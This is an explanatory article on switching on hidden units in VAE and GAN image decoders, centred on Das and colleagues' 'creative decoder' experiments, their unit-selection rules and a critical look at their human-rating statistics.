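# Switching on hidden units in image decoders: which visual attributes they control and what this shows about their roles

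## What is a hidden unit, and what does switching it on mean?

A decoder is the part of an image-generating neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code or z, into a picture. Researchers usually draw the code at random, and a different code gives a different picture. The decoder computes the pixels from the code through several layers of intermediate numbers, called hidden units. Training shapes what these units do but doesn't label them, so nobody knows in advance whether a particular unit in a face decoder is related to glasses.

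To find out what hidden units do, a researcher can run the decoder on a code, overwrite the values of a few units partway through, let the remaining layers run and look at the resulting picture. Das, Quanz and colleagues (*Toward a Neuro-Inspired Creative Decoder*, 2020) did this with units that few training images activate, hoping for more creative output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (*GAN Dissection*, 2018) did it to learn whether a network that generates images of churches and kitchens contains internal variables for objects such as doors and trees.

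### From code to picture

The decoder that Das and colleagues used for handwritten digits takes a code of 50 numbers and passes it through layers of 250, 500 and 1,000 units in turn. An output layer then turns the last 1,000 values into the 784 pixels of a 28×28 greyscale image. Every layer is fully connected, so each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A hidden unit in such a layer is a single neuron, and for any one picture it holds a single number, its activation.

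Decoders for larger pictures need convolutional layers. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a design that many later generators follow. It spreads a 100-number code over a small grid, then enlarges the grid in four steps to a 64×64 picture. The face decoder in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) works the same way. It turns the code into 256 grids of 8×8 values. The next layers hold 256 grids of 16×16, then 128 of 32×32, then 32 of 64×64, and the last layer combines those 32 grids into the red, green and blue channels.

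Each of these grids is a feature map, the output of one filter. The filter is a small window of weights that slides across the previous layer's maps and applies the same weights at every position. Bau and colleagues treat the filter's entire map, called a channel, as one unit, as is usual in work on convolutional generators. A single neuron has only one value to overwrite, but a researcher can overwrite a channel's whole grid or just a patch of it. Positions in the grid roughly match positions in the image, so overwriting a patch at the top left mostly changes the top left of the image.

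### How training sets the weights

Two training methods produced nearly all the decoders in this line of work. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It pairs the decoder with an encoder, a second network that reads a training image and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each entry of the code. The method then draws a code, z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training lowers the sum of two quantities. One is the reconstruction error, the mismatch between the image and its rebuilt version. The other is a penalty on the code,

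½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1),

which measures how far the encoder's output lies from a standard bell curve. The penalty reaches zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, which is also when the code carries no information about the image. Good reconstruction needs an informative code, so training has to settle on a compromise. In the digit model of Das and colleagues the test loss came to 110.0, of which 96.3 was reconstruction error and 13.7 was penalty.

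Because the penalty makes the codes fill a known bell curve, after training anyone can discard the encoder, draw a new z from that curve and decode it into a plausible picture. In plain autoencoders, which lack the penalty, a random code often decodes to nonsense, as Shirvani (2026) notes in *Image Generation Models*. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, which Shirvani attributes to the squared error in the usual reconstruction term, because when several sharp images fit a code equally well, their average gives the lowest error. Das and colleagues had this problem with faces, and multiplied the reconstruction term by ten million to get images clear enough to use.

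Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, replaced reconstruction with a contest. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the decoder goes by the name of generator, G. A discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

and adjusts G to lower it, where x is a real image and E stands for an average. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to the police. With unlimited capacity the contest ends when the generated images match the real ones in distribution and D outputs ½ for everything. In practice D rejects early, crude images so confidently that G gets almost no usable correction, so the same team suggest training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. The generator never compares its output with a real image. All its corrections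 arrive through the discriminator, which plays no part after training.

A VAE decoder and a GAN generator both turn a code into a picture, and Larsen and colleagues trained a single network to do both jobs. The difference is that a pure GAN has no encoder, so a researcher cannot put in a photograph and get its code.

Diffusion models, rather than VAEs or GANs on their own, are now the main way of making images, as *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) acknowledges. Many diffusion systems work on latent codes and use a VAE decoder to turn the final code into pixels. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes VAEs with continuous codes as still the dominant choice for this. Diffusion takes tens to hundreds of passes through a network for each image, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), while a VAE or GAN takes one. A single pass is convenient for experiments on units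 because each unit takes its value only once per image, so experimenters don't have to choose which step to intervene on.

### The training pictures

Six collections of images recur in these experiments.

- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels each, in ten classes.
- *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) copies that format with clothing, shoes and bags, so that it can stand in for MNIST without any change to the code.
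- CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses" or "pale skin".
- FFHQ has photographs of faces from the website Flickr, at a much higher resolution than CelebA.
- WikiArt gathers artworks and sorts them by artist, genre and style.
- LSUN has photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and bedrooms. The bedroom set alone has a little over three million.

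### Off, low-active and dead units

Most of the decoders described here pass each weighted sum through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A unit at zero adds nothing to the next layer, so it is natural to call it "off".

Das and colleagues count a unit as on for an image if its activation exceeds a threshold τ of 10⁻⁷, which for a ReLU unit means practically anything above zero. They then define the percentage activation of unit j as

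a_j = (1/n) Σ 1[d_ji > τ],

where d_ji is the activation of unit j on training image i, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. This is simply the share of the n training images that switch the unit on. They trained the digit model on 55,000 images, so a unit that was on for 550 of them would have a percentage activation of 1%.

A unit is off when it is inactive for a particular image, though it may be on for the next. It is low-active when it is on for only a small share of the training images, and dead when it is on for none. Units are often off. In one layer of the digit model, an average of 792 units were off for any given image. This must be the 1,000-unit layer, because no other layer has that many units. Dead units are less common but not rare. The same model had none in one layer, 132 in another and 127 in a third. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) explains that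 dead units tend to stay dead because, when a unit outputs zero for every training image, the weights leading into it receive little or no correction.

*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) uses "dead" for any unit that is zero for a single input, which is described above as off. Some generators use a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. ArtGAN, the painting model that Das and colleagues borrowed, is one of these generators, so its off units need not be exactly zero.

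### Switching on as a change to one layer

Bau and colleagues have a compact notation for all this. Choose a layer and call its activations r. Let h be all the computation from the code up to that layer, and f all the computation after it. Then

r = h(z) and x = f(r), so x = f(h(z)).

Switching on a set of units U means replacing their entries in r with a chosen high value k before running f. Switching them off means replacing those entries with zero. If r_rest stands for all the other entries,

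x_on = f(k, r_rest) and x_off = f(0, r_rest).

In a toy layer with four units and r = (0, 1.3, 0, 0.4), switching on the third unit at a value of 2 gives (0, 1.3, 2, 0.4), which f turns into a new picture. The code, the weights, the earlier layers and the other three units stay the same, while every later layer recomputes its values from the altered list. Switching the third unit off would change nothing, since it is already at zero in the original list. A researcher therefore has to switch on a unit that is off to see what it can do to a given picture.

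### Moving the code, and watching without touching

The older way to study a generator is to change its input code rather than its hidden units. Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of three generated images for each concept and did arithmetic on the averages. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes the best-known example, in which "man with glasses" minus "man without glasses" plus "woman without glasses" gives a woman with glasses. Larsen and colleagues encoded the CelebA images and computed an attribute vector for each label by subtracting the mean code of the images without the label from the mean code of those with it. Adding the glasses vector to the code of another face and decoding the sum tends to put glasses on that face.

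This is useful for editing images, but we learn little from it about individual units, because a shift in z can change the activation of nearly every unit in every layer. The vectors also capture attributes that tend to occur together in the data. Larsen and colleagues found "man" and "moustache" closely tied, and warned that heavy make-up and lipstick would be hard to separate. Moving z can only produce values of r that h can reach, and with a 50-number code these are a small fraction of the possible settings of 1,000 units, but forcing a unit can push r to combinations that no code would produce.

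Another approach is to record activations without changing them. A researcher runs thousands of codes through the decoder, logs each unit's activation and looks at the pictures on which a given unit was highest. If they all show glasses, the evidence for calling it a "glasses unit" is still only correlational. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in neural networks, uses "correlational" for evidence that an internal quantity rises and falls with some property. Causal evidence requires changing only that quantity and seeing the output change as predicted.

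In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue, about language models, that a correlation between A and B fits equally well with A causing B and with a third factor, a confounder, causing both. In a decoder, the code z is such a confounder, because every unit takes its input from it. Suppose that glasses in the training photographs appear mostly on older faces. The parts of z that go with age would then drive both the units that draw wrinkles and the units that draw glasses, so a unit that draws only wrinkles would look like a glasses unit in the log.

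When a unit is forced on, its value no longer depends on the code z, while the rest of the layer still does. If glasses then appear, shared dependence on z cannot be the explanation. Decoders also allow an unusually clean comparison, because nothing random remains once z and any added noise are held fixed. A researcher can decode the same z with and without the change and attribute every difference between the two pictures to the forced value.

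By the reasoning of Joshi and colleagues, an intervention like this supports the claim that forcing these units on changes the output under the conditions tested, but it does not by itself identify *the* mechanism. A unit that adds glasses when forced on might play no part when the decoder draws glasses unaided. The conclusion can also depend on what the experimenter chooses to replace, what they replace it with and what they measure, even when the model and data stay the same, according to a systematic comparison of such methods cited in *The Weight of Silence*.

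## Which units are switched on, and to what value?

Das and colleagues described four rules for choosing which hidden units to overwrite. They mostly set each chosen unit to twice the highest activation it reached on the training images. The decoder needs no retraining, and only one of the four selection rules needs labelled images.

### The procedure

The steps for making one altered picture are:

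1. Draw a code z at random from the standard bell curve.
2. Run the decoder as far as a chosen layer and record the activation of every unit there.
3. Sort the layer's units into on and off, and set the dead units aside.
4. Choose some of the off units with one of the selection rules.
5. Replace their zeros with high values.
6. Run the remaining layers on the altered list.

In their main experiments, Das and colleagues switched on five units at a time. In the 1,000-unit layer of the digit decoder, about 208 units are on for a typical picture, so five more raise the number by about 2%. But each of the five goes well past its usual range, so the 2% increase understates the disturbance.

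Setting the dead units aside costs nothing. The highest activation of a unit that never fires is zero, and twice zero is still zero.

### The brain analogy

The idea came from neuroscience. Brain-imaging researchers distinguish a default network, active in mind-wandering, remembering and other self-generated thought, from a control (or executive) network, active when a person concentrates on an outside task. When one is active, the other is often quiet. Beaty, Benedek and colleagues (2015), in *Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production*, scanned people during a divergent-thinking task, which calls for many different ideas rather than one right answer, and found increased coupling between regions of the two networks. Das and colleagues cite similar reports for poetry and musical improvisation, and reports that the coupling is stronger in more creative people.

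Neuroscientists also call the default network "task-negative" and the control network "task-positive". Das and colleagues use the units that are on for a picture to represent the task-positive network, and units that are off or rarely on to represent the task-negative one. In this analogy, switching on a few rarely used units alongside the active ones imitates the coupling between the two networks.

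Das and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance is loose, since the decoder does not use its off units for self-generated thought. Another mismatch, which they don't discuss, is that the default network is active when the brain has no outside task, whereas a decoder has only one task and has no resting state. Nothing in the decoder is therefore "task-negative" in the original sense.

Whether the method works does not depend on the brain findings being right. A forced unit's effect on a picture depends on the decoder's weights, and researchers can look for that effect by comparing the pictures with ones made by switching on randomly chosen units. Nor are surprising pictures from a decoder evidence about creative people.

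Das and colleagues also give a reason for their choice that doesn't depend on neuroscience. They regard low-active units as spare capacity left over from training, unimportant for reconstruction but often tied to features of a few particular images. This is plausible. The obvious test is to remove these units and see what gets worse, but they left that for later work.

### Four ways to choose the units

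Most of the rules rely on the correlation between units. Let d_j be the list of unit j's activations on the n training images, and d_h the same list for another unit h in the layer. Their correlation is

R_jh = Cov(d_j, d_h) / √(Var(d_j) · Var(d_h)),

which is near 1 if the two units tend to rise and fall together over the training images and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For a layer of 1,000 units this gives a 1,000 × 1,000 table, which the researcher computes once and reuses for every picture.

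**Low-active** is the rule Das and colleagues used for most of their reported results. It starts from the percentage activation a_j, the share of training images that switch unit j on.

1. Set a cut-off t at a low percentile of the a_j values in the layer.
2. Collect the units that are off for the present code and have a_j ≤ t. Call this set S.
3. Pick one unit, s, at random from S.
4. Add the units in S that correlate most strongly with s, until the group reaches the chosen size.
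5. Switch on the whole group.

The main experiments used units between the 1st and 15th percentiles. These must be percentiles of the live units, because around an eighth of the layer is dead and would otherwise fill most of that band. This gives the digit decoder a pool of about 120 units, most of them off at any given time. The first version of the paper instead counted a unit as low-active if fewer than 15% of the training images switched it on. That cutoff could include much more of the layer, since the average unit there is on for only about 21% of images.

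Step 4 seems to matter little. Das and colleagues got similar results when they picked the rest of the group at random from S.

In the **correlation-based** method, the choice depends on which units are active for the current image. Let A be the set of active units, and let d_h(z) be the activation of unit h for the code z.

1. For every off unit j, compute γ_j = (1/|A|) Σ R_jh · d_h(z), summing over the units h in A. This is an average correlation with the busy units, in which the busiest count most.
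2. Take the fraction κ of off units with the lowest γ_j, and pick one of them, s, at random.
3. Choose the off units that correlate most strongly with s, up to a fraction ρ of the number of units in A.
4. Switch them on. Optionally, switch off the same number of units from among the busy ones.

The correlation rule can pick units that aren't rare. Suppose a unit is on for 40% of the digits, mostly those with loops. The low-active rule would never pick it, but the correlation rule could when the decoder is drawing a 1. The first version of the paper reports this rule at settings of 15% and 35%. In a layer with 208 units on, that would mean switching on roughly 30 and 70 units, far more than the five in the later version.

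**Cluster-based.** This rule works with groups of units that tend to fire together.

1. Once, before generating anything, apply spectral clustering to the table of correlations. Spectral clustering treats the units as a network with strong links between highly correlated units, and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to cut the network where the links are weak.
2. For the present code, compute the share of each cluster's units that are on.
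3. Pick one or more clusters at random from those with the lowest shares.
4. Switch on randomly chosen off units in these clusters until the total reaches the chosen number.

Das and colleagues divided the layer into 11 clusters and picked either one or three of them. They also recorded how active each cluster was for each digit class. The patterns differed between digits, and they took this as a sign that the clusters correspond to digits or parts of digits, though the evidence is only correlational.

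The **non-specific low-active** rule selects units that are not tied to any one class of image, just as the default network is not tied to any one task. Let a_jc be the share of images in class c that switch unit j on.

1. Keep the units whose highest a_jc, over all the classes, is below a threshold.
2. Of these, keep the units whose activity is spread evenly over the classes. The measure is entropy, −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is a_jc divided by its total over all classes, and it must be above a second threshold.
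3. Switch on off units from this group.

Suppose one unit is on for 2% of the images of every digit, and another is on for 20% of the sevens and for nothing else. If the ten digits are equally common, both units have a percentage activation of 2%, so the plain low-active rule treats them alike. But the first unit has an entropy of log₂ 10, about 3.3, and the second has an entropy of 0, so only the first passes the entropy test.

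This rule needs class labels, though Das and colleagues suggest that clusters of similar images could replace them. It also leaves fewer units to choose from, so the altered pictures vary less.

### How high is "on"?

For the value of a switched-on unit, Das and colleagues use the formula

o_j = λ · s(d_j1, …, d_jn),

where s is a statistic of the unit's activations on the n training images, such as the mean or the maximum, and λ is a scaling factor. The main experiments use the maximum and λ = 2. The brain analogy had a practical effect here: they chose a value above the normal range because, by their account, task-negative regions are more active than usual during creative work.

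The choice of statistic matters a lot for units that are seldom on. For example, suppose a hypothetical unit is on for 1% of the training images, with an average activation of 0.8 on those images and a maximum of 1.5. The formula takes the statistic over all the images, including the 99% on which the unit is at zero, so the mean is only 0.008. λ would have to be nearly 190 to scale this mean up to the maximum. The median and the 90th percentile, which the first version of the paper lists as other options, are both zero for this unit, so no λ can raise them.

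The maximum avoids this problem, but it depends on the most extreme image among tens of thousands. Doubling it gives a value that no training image produced, so training never adjusted the later layers to handle it. Faces needed smaller strengths. Other researchers avoid out-of-range values by copying a unit's value from another generated picture, so that each value on its own is one the decoder produces.

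### A worked example

In this invented example, a unit is at 0 for the current image, and its maximum on the training images is 1.5. It feeds a ReLU unit in the next layer through a weight of 0.4. The weighted sum at the ReLU unit is −0.7, so that unit is off.

| λ | Forced value | Added to the next unit's sum | New sum | Next unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
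| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nothing changes along this path at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 the next unit fires and passes a new signal to the rest of the decoder. The unit starts firing at a forced value of 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, or a λ of about 1.17.

Effects can therefore have thresholds. A researcher who tried only λ = 1 might conclude that the two units are unrelated, while one who tried only λ = 2 might conclude that the first unit normally turns on the second. In this example, the first unit never turns on the second by itself on any training image, because its value never exceeds 1.5, but its contribution could still be enough when the second unit's sum starts closer to zero.

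Thresholds also matter when several units are forced together. If two units with these same numbers are both forced to 1.5, each adds 0.6, the sum rises to 0.5 and the next unit fires. Forcing only one would leave the sum at −0.1, too low for the next unit to fire. Testing the units in a cluster one at a time may therefore miss some of the cluster's effects.

Negative weights do the reverse. Suppose the next unit starts at 0.3 and the weight is −0.4. At λ = 1 the sum falls to −0.3, so the unit outputs zero. At λ = 2 the sum falls further, but the output is still zero, so the extra strength has no effect along this path. A forced unit can therefore remove things as well as add them, and the removals can reach their limit while the additions are still growing.

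### Why the third layer?

Das and colleagues changed units in the third layer of the decoder. They argue that units near the code are too early, because units capture structure shared by many images only after a few steps of transformation, and that units near the pixels are too late, because they deal with low-level detail. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it systematically. They mention that changing lower layers also gave a variety of creative results, and they left comparing the layers for future work.

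The position of the third layer also differs between decoders. In the digit and clothing decoders, it is the last hidden layer. Das and colleagues describe the face decoder as the reverse of its encoder, so its first two layers would have 500 and 1,000 units, and its third would be the first of nine convolutional layers. The art generator, from *Improved ArtGAN for Conditional Synthesis of Natural Image and Artwork* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2017), has eight layers, and the third has 256 filters on a 16×16 grid.

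The argument fits the digit decoder badly, and the worked example doesn't fit it either, because the third layer is its last hidden layer. Only the output layer follows, so there is no later ReLU unit to push over a threshold. Switching on unit j adds o_j times its outgoing weights to the 784 sums that become the pixels. This pattern is the same for every code, and switching on five units adds five such patterns. A researcher could work out these patterns from the weights without generating a picture. The code still affects which units are off and which digit the patterns are added to, and a pixel that is already fully white can't get any whiter. Thresholds like the one in the example can arise only in the face and art decoders, or in the digit decoder when the change is in an earlier layer.

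### From ReLU decoders to the art generator

The definitions above assume a VAE with ReLU units, but Tan and colleagues' art generator is not a VAE and uses leaky ReLU throughout. An earlier paper on the model, *ArtGAN* (2017), lists plain ReLU for a smaller, six-layer generator, but the trained genre model that Tan and colleagues offer for download matches the later design.

With a slope of 0.2, a common choice, a sum of −1 becomes −0.2, and the "off" unit passes that value to the next layer. Switching the unit on therefore both removes the negative value and supplies a large positive one.

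Doubling a unit's mean can lower its value if the mean is negative. Suppose a unit sits at −0.2 for 99% of pictures and averages 0.8 on the rest. Its mean is about −0.19, and doubling that gives −0.38, so the formula would push the unit further down instead of switching it on. Using the maximum avoids this problem for any unit that is sometimes positive.

Leaky units also soften thresholds. If the next-layer unit in the worked example were leaky, its output would start at −0.14, rise to −0.02 at λ = 1 and reach 0.5 at λ = 2. Setting λ = 1 would then have a small effect instead of none.

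The training statistics also need a substitute. Das and colleagues define a unit's activation on a training image by encoding the image and decoding the result, but the art generator has no encoder that turns a painting into one of its codes. The natural substitute is to run the generator on many random codes and log the activations. Each run also needs a label for one of ten genres. If the sample has equal numbers of each genre, a unit that is on for every portrait and nothing else will be on for a tenth of the pictures, so it could be classed as low-active overall even though its activity is ordinary for portraits.

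Finally, Das and colleagues do not say whether a "neuron" in a convolutional layer is a whole channel or a single position in one. The third layer of the art generator has 256 channels and 65,536 positions. Five channels make up 2% of the layer, and forcing them can change the painting anywhere. Five positions make up less than 0.01% of it, and each corresponds to a patch of about 8×8 pixels in the 128×128 picture, though later filters spread the effect somewhat. The definition also affects how units are selected, because the formulas require one activation per picture. A position has one, but a channel has 256, so it could count as on when one of them is positive, when most are, or when their average is. Anyone repeating the art experiment would have to settle this before choosing units.

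## Does it matter which units, and how many?

If low-active units are special, switching on five of them should change a picture differently from switching on five randomly chosen units that are off. Das and colleagues tested this on three VAEs, one trained on MNIST digits, one on Fashion-MNIST clothing and one on both. Low-active units did better on digits and on clothing, though flaws in the design make it hard to say by how much. On the combined data, the difference from random units was too small to distinguish from chance.

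### How people rated the pictures

The low-active and random methods each switched on five units in the third layer. A third method added random noise to some of the layer's units, and regular decoding left the units unchanged. Nine people then labelled about 500 pictures per dataset. They knew what the training images looked like, but not which method had made each picture.

The raters had four labels. "Not novel or creative" meant that a picture resembled the training data. "Novel but not creative" meant that it was different but did not seem meaningful or useful, and "creative" meant that it was different and did. The last option was "inconclusive". These are the shares of pictures that received each label:

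| Dataset | Method | Creative | Novel but not creative | Not novel or creative | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Low-active | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| | Random | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| | Noise | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| | Regular | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Low-active | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | Random | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| | Noise | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
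| | Regular | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Combined | Low-active | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | Random | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| | Noise | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| | Regular | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The creative digits mostly looked more like symbols from an unknown script than like digits. The creative clothes were still recognisable and included a shirt with one sleeve, a sock and a bag with a lopsided handle. On the combined data, the unmodified decoder already scored 0.23, so low-active units added only three points. Das and colleagues suggest that a VAE trained on both digits and clothes blends unrelated kinds of object even when its decoder is unmodified.

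On Fashion-MNIST and the combined data, the low-active method did better than the random one because raters found more of its unfamiliar pictures meaningful. The total share of unfamiliar pictures, found by adding the two "novel" columns, was the same for both methods, at 79% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on the combined data. On MNIST, low-active units also produced more unfamiliar pictures, 89% against 70%.

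Das and colleagues checked the differences with chi-squared tests and G-tests, which assess whether two sets of labels could plausibly come from the same distribution. Low-active decoding differed significantly from every other method on every dataset (p < 0.05), except from random units on the combined data.

A significant result here doesn't have to mean more creative pictures. On the combined data, the shares of pictures labelled creative under low-active decoding and noise are one percentage point apart, too small a difference to detect with a sample of this size. The significant result must come from differences in the other labels, such as the 51% of noisy pictures that looked ordinary, against 17% of the low-active ones.

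The Fashion-MNIST result against random units is harder to explain. If each method supplied a quarter of the 500 pictures, the shares in the table give a chi-squared value of about 4.2, but the threshold for p < 0.05 with four labels is 7.8. Reaching it with the same shares would take about 230 pictures per method. Perhaps the tests were run on individual ratings instead of pictures, but nine ratings of the same picture are not independent. On MNIST the same calculation gives about 16, well above the threshold.

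### Three votes out of nine

A picture counted towards these shares only if enough raters agreed on its label. The paper's text gives the threshold as more than three matching votes, but the caption of its results table gives it as three or more.

If all nine people rated every picture, the three-vote rule excludes nothing, because nine votes spread over four labels always give at least one label three votes. A 3–3–2–1 split even satisfies the rule for two labels at once. Requiring four votes is only slightly stricter, since nine people choosing labels at random would give some label at least four votes on about 63% of pictures.

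The published paper gives no agreement score for the nine raters. Das and colleagues do give one for an earlier study, in which ten people used the labels "creative", "garbage", "not creative" and "not sure". They used Fleiss' kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, define as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the share of rater pairs who agree about a picture, averaged over all the pictures. P_e is the share that would agree if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

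The earlier study reported κ scores of −0.47 on MNIST, −0.46 on Fashion-MNIST and −0.38 on the combined data. Das and colleagues read these as low agreement, which they attributed to the subjective nature of creativity. But κ cannot be this low when ten people all rate every picture. If every picture splits them five against five between the same two labels, 20 of the 45 pairs of raters still agree, so P_o is 0.44. P_e is 0.5, which makes κ −0.11. With J raters, κ cannot go below −1/(J − 1), so a score of −0.47 is possible only with two or three raters per picture.

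Either each picture had very few raters or something went wrong in the calculation. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of raters for every item and does not work when ratings are missing. This problem would arise if ten people each rated a different part of the pool.

The nine raters in the later study may also have divided up the pictures. If so, three matching votes could mean that everyone who saw a picture agreed, and the rule would be strict instead of empty.

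### The creativity filter

For the modified decoding methods, Das and colleagues mixed in some pictures that had passed a "creativity filter", so the rated pictures were not a random sample of what each method produced. To pass, a picture had to be unusually far from the training data on several distance measures, with a cut-off based on 20,000 regular pictures. A classifier's confidence also had to be lower for the picture than for a typical test image, but higher than for random pixels, to keep out garbage.

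The earlier study reported filtered and unfiltered pictures separately, and this gives some idea of how much the filter matters. These are the shares that its raters called creative:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-active, filtered | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Low-active, unfiltered | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Noise | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
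| Regular | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Filtering added 13 points on MNIST and 11 on Fashion-MNIST. In the later study, the gap between low-active and random units was 15 and 10 points on the same datasets. The earlier results include filtered versions only for the low-active rule and its non-specific variant. If the later study also filtered only those, the filter could explain much of the gap.

Filtering probably doesn't explain all of the low-active units' advantage, because their unfiltered pictures also beat random ones on all three datasets in the earlier study. I would put more weight on that comparison than on the headline figures if there weren't doubts about the agreement between its raters. On Fashion-MNIST, the raters still called 53% of the unfiltered low-active pictures garbage, compared with 59% for random units.

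### Measuring novelty without raters

Das and colleagues also calculated several measures of novelty that need no human judgement. The most useful here is reconstruction distance,

D_r = min_z ‖x − x̂(z)‖,

where x is the picture being measured and x̂(z) is what the unmodified decoder makes from the code z. The bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. D_r is therefore the distance from a picture to the nearest one that the decoder can make unaided. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1, and turning 24 of them white gives about 4.9.

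With five units on, the average distance on MNIST was 4.87 for low-active units and 4.21 for random ones, compared with 1.78 for noise and 1.45 for regular decoding. Regular decoding should give zero, since the decoder can make its own pictures. Presumably the calculation encoded each picture and decoded the result instead of searching for the best possible code, which would make all the distances somewhat too large. Decoding a point halfway between the codes of two different digits gave 1.48, hardly more than regular decoding, so moving the code this way did not produce the pictures that forcing units on did.

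A picture far from normal output is unusual but not necessarily good. On MNIST, Das and colleagues found an average distance of 5.36 for pictures that raters called creative, 5.49 for those called novel but not creative, and 3.08 for ordinary ones. On the combined data, the creative pictures were closer to normal output than the merely novel ones, at 4.72 against 5.21. Combining several measures helped a little. A classifier that used all of them predicted the Fashion-MNIST ratings with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for the best single measure.

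The distances also show that the methods disturbed the pictures by different amounts, which weakens the comparison between methods. Noise barely disturbed the pictures. Even with noise in 25 units, the average distance on MNIST was only 2.60, less than the 3.08 for a single low-active unit. The low ratings for noise are therefore almost no evidence about whether the choice of units matters.

Random units are a fairer comparison but still not an equal one, because both methods set each unit to twice its own maximum. A group with higher maxima or larger outgoing weights therefore changes the picture more. This would be easy to correct in the digit decoder, where the third layer feeds directly into the pixels. A researcher could adjust the activation strength until both groups changed the picture by the same amount before asking people to rate the results.

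The random groups also contained some low-active units. In the digit decoder, about 120 of the roughly 660 live off units are low-active, so a random group of five includes about one on average. Excluding them would probably have widened the gap.

### From one unit to 25

Das and colleagues repeated the measurements with between 1 and 25 units switched on, making 15,000 pictures for each setting. The average reconstruction distances were:

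| Units on | MNIST, low-active | MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, low-active | Fashion-MNIST, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 2.60 | 3.77 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 4.87 | 4.21 | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 5.15 | 4.71 | 5.70 | 5.45 |
| 15 | 5.21 | 4.81 | 5.31 | 5.49 |
| 20 | 5.28 | 4.80 | 4.82 | 5.45 |
| 25 | 5.34 | 4.76 | 4.24 | 5.39 |

Most of the effect comes from the first few units switched on. On MNIST, one low-active unit produces nearly half the increase over regular decoding that five units produce, and going from five units to 25 adds less than 0.5.

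The table also allows a rough check on the problem of unequal disturbance. On Fashion-MNIST, 15 random units reach the same distance as five low-active ones, but on MNIST no number of random units does, because the average peaks at 4.81 and then falls. This suggests that, on digits, low-active units add a different kind of pattern and not just a stronger one. Switching on a random unit may often add a stroke that belongs to some common digit, and the VAE can partly reproduce the result. A low-active unit would more often add something that the decoder rarely draws. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have checked it by looking at the patterns.

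On Fashion-MNIST, the low-active distance peaks at ten units and then falls steeply, and by 15 units the random method gives a larger distance. Das and colleagues explain that pictures become less varied as more units are switched on, and can end up as one static image. Each forced unit adds a fixed pattern to the picture, as in the digit decoder. The picture still depends mostly on the code when a few units are on, but with 25 on, the added patterns outweigh the code's effect and many pixels become pure black or white.

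The patterns also become more alike from one picture to the next as the groups get larger. Two random groups of five from a pool of 100 units share 0.25 units on average, while two groups of 25 share about six. Switching on the entire pool would add the same pattern every time. As the outputs converge on one distorted image, the average distance approaches that image's distance. For clothing, the VAE can apparently reproduce this image fairly well.

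The shared image is not necessarily so close to normal output. The non-specific rule has fewer units to choose from, so it should converge sooner, but its distance on Fashion-MNIST rose from 4.50 at five units to 7.28 at 25.

In the published paper, Das and colleagues also suggest that the fall happens because the low-active units run out and the method starts switching on more ordinary ones. This doesn't fit the numbers very well, because the band between the 1st and 15th percentiles should hold about 100 units in the clothing decoder, so switching on 25 would not exhaust it.

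The in-domain score also indicates that switching on more low-active units made the Fashion-MNIST pictures stranger, even as the reconstruction distance shrank. This score comes from a classifier trained to recognise the codes of ordinary images, and a lower score means a stranger picture. It fell from 467 with ten low-active units to 251 with 25. With 25 random units, which include plenty of ordinary ones, the score was 765.

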